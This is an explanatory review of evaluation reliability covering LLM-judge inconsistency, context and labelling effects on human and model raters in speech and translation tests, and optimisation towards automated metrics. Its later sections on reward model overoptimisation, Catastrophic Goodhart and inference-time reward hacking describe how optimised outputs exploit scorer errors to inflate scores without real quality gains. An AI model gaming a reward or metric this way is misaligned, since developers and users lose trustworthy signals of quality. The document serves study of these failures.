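Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge's verdict can change when it sees the same input again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.56 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B.

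These judges were far less repeatable than the ones Norman and colleagues tested, which had an average self-agreement of 0.943 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues used different models and a different temperature, which they set to 0 to remove most of the randomness.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared two remedies on a task where the judge decides whether a summary contradicts its source. The table shows accuracy against human labels, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

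| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |

A majority vote improved results by one to three points at three times the cost, but Qwen still got about a fifth of the cases wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off randomness hurts accuracy, but the drops were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The main drawback of turning off randomness is that developers can no longer see which cases are close, because a judge that would have split its votes gives the same answer every time.

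The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library from the American research organisation RAND, tests a judge by altering the outputs in a benchmark. Some alterations, such as new formatting or a paraphrase, should not change the verdict, while others reverse the correct verdict. RAND's researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them.

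## Experiments on context and perceived quality

Listeners tend to rate the same synthetic voice sample lower after a human recording than after another synthetic voice. Context, meaning anything a rater sees or hears besides the output, can shift people's scores by up to one point on a five-point scale. It changes the ranking of systems less often, but has done so in some important cases. Context also shifts the scores given by language-model judges, and in one experiment it affected them more than people's scores.

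Suppose systems A and B score 4.2 and 3.9 in one listening test, and a tougher test lowers both scores by 0.6. A still leads when a developer tests the two together, but a developer who compares A's score from the tougher test (3.6) with B's from the easier one (3.9) would wrongly pick B. If the tougher test instead lowers A by 0.6 but B by only 0.2, B leads 3.7 to 3.6 even when the same people rate both.

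### The other systems in the test

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the samples are, a habit called range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it with the 187 speech systems they had tested in 2021. They selected the better half, then kept halving the set until 11 were left, running a new test at each step. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one test.

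| Systems in the test | Largest fall in any system's score | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) | Kendall's tau with the original order of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.66 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.48 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.24 |

In the original test, nobody gave the lowest rating to a sample from the top 11 systems, but many listeners did when they heard only those 11. High ratings were still more common than low ones, so listeners kept some absolute sense of quality.

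The narrower range may not explain the whole fall. The original listeners were native Japanese speakers and the new ones were native English speakers, who may be stricter about English speech. The comparison is cleaner for one system from 2011, which native English speakers rated both in a test with 23 systems and in one with 11. Its score was 0.89 below the original in the larger test and 1.28 below in the smaller one, so removing the other 12 systems probably lowered its score by about 0.4 points.

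Only two pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly in the original test, and both kept their order in the new tests, so the falling tau is weak evidence that the ranking changed. The 93-system test found 11 significant differences with 128 ratings per system, while the original found two with 304. Leaving out weak systems therefore seems to help listeners separate the strong ones, but the resulting scores mean little outside the test.

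Researchers who copy scores from old papers risk comparing ratings collected under different conditions. Tacotron 2, a speech system, had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that stronger competitors may have lowered the score, though the studies also used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system.

A translation experiment found a far smaller effect. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score ten Japanese translations of English texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine came from machines and one from a person, and the translators saw one to four at a time. A translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it.

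The loss of 0.5 points in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment is 0.5% of the scale, while the fall of 1.28 in Cooper and Yamagishi's, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 32%. But 1.28 is the largest fall for a single system, and 0.5 is an average. Cooper and Yamagishi also removed the weak systems from the whole test, whereas Zouhar and colleagues changed only which translations shared a screen. Each of their translators eventually saw all ten versions of a document and could go back to revise earlier scores. Their guidelines also described what each band of scores meant, such as 65 to 80 for a translation that needed light proofreading. The small loss therefore shows only the effect of changing which translations appear together on a screen, and removing the worst translations from the whole test might have had a larger effect.

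The average score varied with the number of translations on the screen. In the published figures, it was 72.9 with one translation per screen, 79.7 with two and 76.9 with three. The ranking changed little, with 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order with one translation per screen as with three, though the human translation rose from fifth place to third. Each translator scored a given document in only one of these layouts, so differences between translators may account for some of these changes.

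### The surrounding text

A translated sentence can be good on its own but poor in the context of its document. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested a claim, based on ratings of single sentences, that a Chinese–English system had matched professional translators on news. Using the same translations, they asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, first for single sentences and then for whole articles. The table leaves out ties.

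| Question | Unit | Chose human | Chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the source better? | sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Which conveys the source better? | document | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | sentence | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | document | 99 | 44 |

On the first question, the raters slightly preferred the machine's output when they saw individual sentences, though not significantly. When they saw whole documents, they significantly preferred the human's. The ranking reversed, so rescaling the scores could not remove the difference.

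For example, one article described a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used three different names for it in six sentences. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice this inconsistency.

Only four translators answered each question, and their agreement was low, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The machine also translated each sentence separately, so newer systems that process the whole document may make fewer mistakes that span several sentences. Raters still need context to catch such mistakes, and WMT's raters now see the surrounding document.

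*Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison at Google with synthetic and human readings of news articles. Listeners rated single sentences, whole paragraphs, or a sentence that followed one or two others. Synthetic sentences scored higher after synthetic speech than on their own, and lowest after human speech. In a second experiment with conversations, synthetic lines scored 3.8 to 4.0 alone and 4.3 to 4.4 after another synthetic voice.

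The rise is hard to interpret because the question also changed: listeners rated how natural a sentence sounded in isolation, but how appropriate it was when it followed another sentence. The drop after human speech is better evidence, since the question and the samples stayed the same and only the preceding voice changed. *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (Kenter, 2019) attributes the drop to anchoring, in which the synthetic voice sounds less natural next to very good speech.

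Sentence scores also predicted paragraph scores poorly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best sentence in a paragraph, 0.30 for the average sentence and 0.23 for the worst, although the researchers had suspected that a paragraph sounds only as good as its worst sentence. Noise must partly explain the low correlations, because each score came from only eight ratings. Human speech scored higher than synthetic speech in every format, but the study used only one synthesis method, so it doesn't show whether listeners would rank competing synthetic voices differently when rating paragraphs.

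### Instructions, listeners and reference recordings

*Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) reports more than ten listening tests on the same 200 recordings from three speech systems and a human reader. Across these tests, the three systems ranked in at least three different orders. The table shows the mean opinion scores under four sets of instructions.

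| Instructions | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Naturalness, labels with descriptions | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Naturalness, with a list of faults to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS ranks first, second or last depending on the instructions. A different order for distortion is expected, because distortion is a separate quality from naturalness. The changes in order across the three versions of the naturalness question are more troubling, but the gaps are small and each set of instructions went to a different group of nine people. Another test in the study used the same recruitment website, the same country and the instructions in the second row, but didn't require English as a first language. VITS scored higher than Tacotron 2 in that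 test, 3.12 to 3.02. The choice of listeners may therefore affect the ranking as much as the wording does.

Screening listeners had a clearer effect. On Amazon's crowdsourcing site, an unscreened group scored FastSpeech 2 at 3.70 and Tacotron 2 at 3.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then gave 90 experienced workers ten pairs of recordings, one human and one synthetic, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human recordings. When only the 29 best performers took the listening test, Tacotron 2 beat FastSpeech 2 by 3.51 to 3.17, and the differences between all three systems tested were significant. Careless ratings pull every system's score towards the same average, which can hide a real ranking. Readers often cannot check for this, because none of the 80 speech papers the researchers surveyed gave enough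 detail for others to repeat the listening test.

A reference recording can also change the scores. In a MUSHRA test, listeners hear several versions of a sentence on one page and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is a human recording labelled as the reference, and an unlabelled copy of it is among the samples to rate. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) ran these tests in Hindi and Tamil, with and without the labelled recording. Their study had 492 listeners in all.

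| Language and format | Best synthetic voice | Hidden human recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, labelled reference | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, no labelled reference | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |
| Tamil, labelled reference | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| Tamil, no labelled reference | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the label shrank the gap between human and synthetic speech but left the three synthetic voices in the same order in both languages. A developer could have safely used either format to choose among the synthetic voices, but not to judge whether one had caught up with human speech. When Tamil listeners compared the best synthetic voice directly with human speech, they slightly preferred the synthetic voice, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3.

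Varadhan and colleagues conclude that listeners had been rating how closely each voice matched the reference. As further evidence, they cite a muffled copy of the human recording, which outscored all three synthetic voices in Hindi. But the muffled copy also outscored them when listeners had no labelled reference, so listeners may simply have liked its human rhythm and intonation.

### Expectations and labels

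People also bring expectations to an evaluation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a message to a recruiter. Each person first saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse model from the same family.

Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though two-thirds of the first group were using the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the second group were using the strongest. The groups differed in this way because a model could receive a flattering description only if there was a better model in the same family.

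The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, but the actual model did. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another. A small effect of the description could therefore have gone undetected.

Morabito and colleagues go beyond their experiment when they extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. Participants in the experiment rated a named model after a whole session. Chatbot Arena's models are anonymous, so a model's reputation can affect a vote only if the voter recognises the model's style.

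Labelling a work as AI-made can lower its ratings too. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets had written them than when told that an AI program had. Some of that difference may reflect respect for the poets rather than dislike of AI. Readers who were told nothing about authorship still rated poems 0.89 points higher when they believed a human had written them, although they guessed the author correctly only 47.3% of the time. They may have decided that a poem was human because they liked it.

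Other experiments have found no such penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, and the label had no reliable effect on ratings of enjoyment or originality. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice to human advice even when the labels were wrong. The penalty seems to depend on the kind of writing, and perhaps on how much readers value the person behind it. It matters most when a study compares AI with human work, because outputs from two AI systems would carry the same label.

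### What else a language-model judge sees

Language-model judges can be more sensitive to labels than people are. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models chose between passages by GPT-4 and translated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau. Swapping the authorship labels shifted both groups' choices towards whichever passage was labelled as human. Around an even split, the published effect sizes correspond to a shift of about 14 percentage points for people and 34 for the models.

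Claims about what other readers preferred can also change a model's judgment. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return a choice or a score without an explanation. They added invented feedback to pairs of texts, saying that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one and 20% the other, and told the models to judge only the texts. When they swapped the percentages, Perplexity Decider changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs of humorous texts, Jev on 22.0% and Clef Flash on 10.1%. Perplexity Decider was the most consistent of the three when an identical request was repeated, changing its choice on only 0.08% of pairs.

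One model, Clef, agreed with people less on helpfulness when it was asked which response was worse instead of which was better, with agreement falling from 61.9% to 46.1%. It named the same response as both better and worse on 67.7% of pairs, apparently because it had not adapted to the reversed question.

Changing the rating scale mostly shifted scores up or down, with less effect on how outputs ranked. A seven-step humour scale lowered Jev's scores by 7.6 points out of 100, but across formats its scores had rank correlations of at least 0.96 with the original scores. Clef's rankings were less stable when it rated the relevance of summaries, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

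Developers often put many items into one prompt to save money, which makes each item part of the context for the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured the effect with harmful comments, students' short answers and product or business reviews. They had models judge 2,000 items of each kind in random batches of 25, then again in reshuffled batches. Reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of yes-or-no decisions on the comments and student answers with five small models, and 6% to 15% with four larger ones. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed 4% to 8% with the small models. Reviews were easier to judge, and only 3% to 4% of those decisions changed.

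A check against human labels would hardly have revealed the problem. On the two harder tasks, batching changed the small models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Accuracy can stay the same because new errors replace old ones. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two groupings, and e₁₂ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, then

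share of decisions that change = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

If a judge evaluates the same items twice and gets 25% wrong each time, but only 15% wrong both times, its accuracy stays at 75% even though 20% of its decisions change.

Small movements in a score can also flip many decisions. Suppose the judge's underlying scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is at the median, and the scores in the two groupings have a correlation of ρ. Then

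share of decisions that change = arccos(ρ) / π

Decisions change in 4.5% of cases at a correlation of 0.99 and in 14.4% at 0.90. A judge can therefore rank items in almost the same order and still decide many borderline cases differently.

Xie and Alanwar had the small models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between groupings remained. Some of the remaining effect comes from which items share the batch, which reordering cannot change. Batching also changed how severe some judges were overall. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when judging them one at a time, but 31% in batches. The researchers recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and reusing the model's stored processing of the instructions to recover most of the savings from batching.

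People wrote all of these items, so the figures may differ for AI outputs. Randomly mixing all the AI systems' outputs within batches should spread the effect fairly evenly across systems, while giving each system its own batches could bias the ranking.

A judge may also see the discussion that led to an answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had AI agents revise their answers after reading those of six invented peers. Six judges then rated each revised answer twice, once with the peers' answers visible and once without. On questions about common misconceptions, seeing the peers' answers led Mistral 7B to give higher ratings when all the peers were right and lower ratings when all were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o, did the opposite, and one judge's ratings hardly changed. Opposite shifts like these can cancel out, so the average rating from such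 a panel could look steady. The analysis did not check whether each revised answer agreed with the peers, so it does not show whether the judges were following them.

### Context that a fair rating needs

Hiding all context would make some ratings worse. In the same study, Guerra and colleagues had four of the judges use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Showing the judges the correct answer raised the average rating of right answers from 3.91 to 4.90 and lowered that of wrong answers from 2.32 to 1.60, which doubled the gap.

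To decide what raters should see, it is useful to ask whether the information changes what a good output would be. The rest of an article changes this for a translated passage, because the translator has to keep terms consistent. The quality of the neighbouring translation doesn't change it, nor does a label that flatters the author. Reader feedback is a harder case. If 80% of readers really preferred a joke, that would be evidence that it is funny, but a judge that relies on this evidence is no longer an independent check on readers' opinions.

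Raters often need to know who is asking in order to judge personal advice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety scores a language-model judge gave with and without details of the user's situation. The scores differed significantly, most of all for highly vulnerable users, whose answers the judge rated as less safe when it had those details. Adding realistic personal details to the user's question improved the answers slightly but did not close the gap between the two sets of scores.

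A model can also answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested five chatbots with questions about recovery from opioid addiction, written as if by a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner. Compared with answers to the same question with no asker specified, answers to patients and caregivers contained at least 15% less knowledge by the study's measure, but were more supportive and easier to read. Answers to practitioners contained as much knowledge but were less supportive. A rater who sees only the question cannot judge whether the simpler answer is a failure or a sensible adjustment, because that depends on what the patient needed to know.

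## Experiments that optimise outputs towards a metric

Developers use automated scorers to produce outputs as well as to rank them. They can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model to score higher. Both methods favour outputs that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that agrees with people on ordinary outputs can be unreliable on these. In experiments with human raters, optimising towards a metric improved some outputs and made others worse, but the automated scores rose in both cases.

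### Why selection finds a scorer's errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across ordinary answers, the score then correlates fairly well with quality, at 0.71.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, and so for half of that lead:

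expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 2.50 × 1/2 = 1.25

| Answers to choose from | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection still improves quality here, but the score rises by twice the real gain, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A writes 16 answers and submits the one this scorer rates highest, while system B writes a single answer with an average quality of 2.00. The scorer gives A 2.50 and B 2.00, although B's answers are better by 0.75.

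When a metric's errors are normally distributed, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set always improves quality on average, but not if huge errors are common enough. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x, the largest error among 10,000 answers is typically in the thousands, and the second largest is thousands lower. Quality varies by only a few points, so the answer with the largest error gets the top score regardless of its quality. On average, that answer is hardly better than one picked at random.

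Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that selection can fail to improve quality at all when the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

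The usual safeguard in training is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if the model produces every output with the same probability as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail. Suppose one output in a million has an undeserved score of a million. A model that learns to produce it once in 10,000 outputs raises its average score by about 99, but the divergence is tiny because its other outputs are almost exactly as likely as before.

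The study found little sign of heavy-tailed errors in practice. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Normal-looking scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and the study covered only two reward models, both small by current standards.

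*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in a metric does no harm, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. The harmful errors favour the kind of output that optimisation finds. The paper cites a case in which a rewritten prompt raised a model's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting it to mimic the expected wording, while its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

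*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold. A developer can't locate this peak from the scorer's output, because the scores rise both before and after it.

### Curves measured with a stand-in for people

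Mapping the rise and fall takes far more ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, much as a developer trains a reward model on human preferences. They then optimised answers towards a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

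They tried two methods. Best-of-n selection keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, and its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the gold scores:

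best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from 60,000 answers would lower the gold score to 1.16, even though the chosen answer's proxy score would be higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

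Independent normal error cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because it halves the gain in the example above but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues also calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, and collecting fresh labels for a new reward model in each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k if α and β stayed constant, but they did not test this.

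The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of human raters. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, but not how far the gold model's labels differ from what people want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may share errors, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. Human ratings could therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest.

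Later studies extended the curves but also used substitutes for human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts instead of people's, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in judged quality.

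Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the calculation. If K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

Optimising beyond ln M therefore brings no further gain, and more data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

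### Translations chosen by a metric

Translation researchers have tested this kind of optimisation with human raters, mainly using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The translation model first writes perhaps 100 versions of a sentence. Since a new text has no human reference, a metric such as COMET scores each version using the others as references, and the program keeps the version with the highest average score. The idea is that a translation resembling most of the alternatives is probably safe.

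With three candidates, the calculation could look like this:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | 0.55 |

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 128 candidates need about 16,000 comparisons. Ordinary best-of-n selection takes less computation because it scores each candidate once, using a metric that needs no reference, and keeps the best.

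*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used MBR decoding to find which mistakes COMET overlooks. In one case, the source gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the translation selected with COMET gave 1980, though most candidates usually had such numbers right. The researchers checked by hand the numbers in translations between English and German. About 4.5% were wrong in translations chosen with BLEU or the character-overlap metric chrF++, compared with 7.2% for one version of COMET and 16.6% for another.

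COMET had done much better in an ordinary test, a 2021 WMT evaluation in which it mostly preferred a correct human translation to a copy with swapped numbers. Those two translations differed only in their numbers, whereas the 100 candidates differed in many ways, and COMET penalised a wrong number too lightly compared with other flaws. Retraining it on artificial examples of these mistakes reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

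### When a different metric does the scoring

Researchers knew that a metric would overrate translations selected for their high scores on it, so some of them evaluated the results with a different metric. This works when the two metrics' errors are independent. In the selection example, the answer that the first scorer rates highest out of 16 has an average quality of 1.25, and the first scorer overrates it by 1.25 on average. A second scorer with independent errors would correctly rate it 1.25 on average. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second scorer overrates the answer by an average of 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 and gives it an average rating of 2.00.

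Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared such scores with human ratings. They generated 128 candidate translations per passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics, alone and in combination, to choose among them. Raters marked errors under MQM in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The table shows the average penalty they gave and automated scores averaged over 14 language pairs. Lower penalties and MetricX scores are better.

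| How the program chose | Human penalty | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time ("greedy") | 1.52 | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| Best score on MetricX-QE, which needs no reference | 1.77 | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| Several metrics, including overlap metrics | 1.27 | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Several metrics, without overlap metrics | 1.28 | 0.97 | 85.8 | 56.1 |

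People gave the translations chosen by MetricX-QE significantly higher penalties than the greedy ones, yet XCOMET-XXL, a metric from a different family, scored them higher. It also scored them slightly above the first combination's choices, although people preferred the combination's. The overlap metric chrF correctly scored the choices of the two single metrics below the greedy translations, but it did the same to the second combination's choices, which people preferred to the greedy translations. An unrelated metric can therefore help identify an overrated system, but a lower score from it doesn't by itself prove that quality fell.

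Optimising towards a metric mainly made the translations less accurate. Penalties for inaccuracy averaged 0.80 for the greedy translations and 1.06 for those chosen using MetricX-QE, while penalties for poor fluency hardly differed. In one passage, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent sentence saying that the item was out of stock. MBR may encourage such mistakes because it favours candidates that resemble the others, and an invented detail that appears in many candidates makes them more alike.

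Only one person rated each passage, so individual scores are noisy, although that person rated every version of the passage. The raters gave the professional reference translations an average penalty of 1.80, which was worse than most of the machine's versions received. Either the references were poor or the machine's translations had become better than professional ones.

### Metric interference and a correction

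*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. The paper found that the effect of this interference depends on how directly the metric shapes the outputs.

In the milder case, the researchers used a metric only to select training data. They trained a small translation model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a metric. For English–Chinese, choosing with COMETKiwi rather than at random improved the model's results on all nine metrics, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Nobody collected human ratings for these models, but the agreement across metrics suggests a real improvement.

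MBR distorted the scores more. Using COMET to choose among 20 candidates for each English–Chinese translation raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The COMET gain was partly an artefact, although in normal use a lead of more than one point predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. Even translations whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost two COMET points on average, and choosing with BLEURT, another trained metric, also inflated COMET scores. The distortion also appeared when COMET was compared with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition. Language-model judges showed a similar pattern. Translations chosen using one such judge, Prometheus 2, gained half a point on its own scale but lost 0.8 points on COMET.

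The team's correction, MintAdjust, tries to estimate the COMET score that a translation would have received without interference. The researchers train a statistical model on translations that no metric has selected, to predict their COMET scores from several other metrics. They then apply the model to the translations that COMET selected and replace the inflated scores with its predictions. The method needs no human ratings.

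They tested it on Tower-v2, a 2024 system that used COMET for MBR decoding. Tower-v2 came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ratings. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of agreement with human rankings, for pairs of systems that include Tower-v2.

| Scorer | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
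| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching from COMET to another metric did not help, and MintAdjust's average gain over COMET was close to zero. A version that used a different set of metrics and more training systems reached 0.866, but the researchers tried many versions on the same test data. A plain average of that set of metrics reached 0.846. The correction therefore looks useful mainly as a way to combine metrics.

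### Choosing the best of several chatbot answers

A scorer can also fail at selection because its scores carry too little information about which answer to a given prompt is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four Llama answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

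Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, just as a translation metric's correlation can rise because it tracks how hard each sentence is. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. In the normal model used earlier, a scorer captures a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation with quality, so a judge with a correlation of 0.27 should capture about 27%.

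Ties may account for part of the remaining shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it had to separate. If four answers should score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 but tie for first place, choosing among them at random yields 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier for both methods. Direct comparison also did not always help as much with four answers to choose from. The study used the dataset's reference scores and collected no new human votes, so the results measure how well GPT-5 matched those scores and only indirectly how well its choices would please people.

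### Optimisation that raised human ratings

Several earlier experiments found that people preferred translations chosen by a single trained metric, the best-known case being BLEURT. Amrhein and Sennrich note that if the translation model is strong enough, people prefer MBR with BLEURT to beam search, the standard method, which looks for the most probable translation. For English–German, professional translators' average penalty fell from 2.03 with beam search to 1.57 with one version of BLEURT, although the BLEU score also fell, from 34.3 to 29.2. For German–English, where the penalty was already low at 0.345, the improvement was too small to be significant.

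The amount of selection doesn't explain why BLEURT succeeded where MetricX later failed, because BLEURT was used to choose from 1,000 candidates and MetricX from only 128. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the translation models had changed. Older models often wrote clumsy sentences, which selecting with a metric could help to avoid. Gemini's translations were already fluent, so better wording could add little, and the metric's failure to detect some errors in meaning mattered more. They also considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text had made the metrics less reliable, but found no clear pattern.

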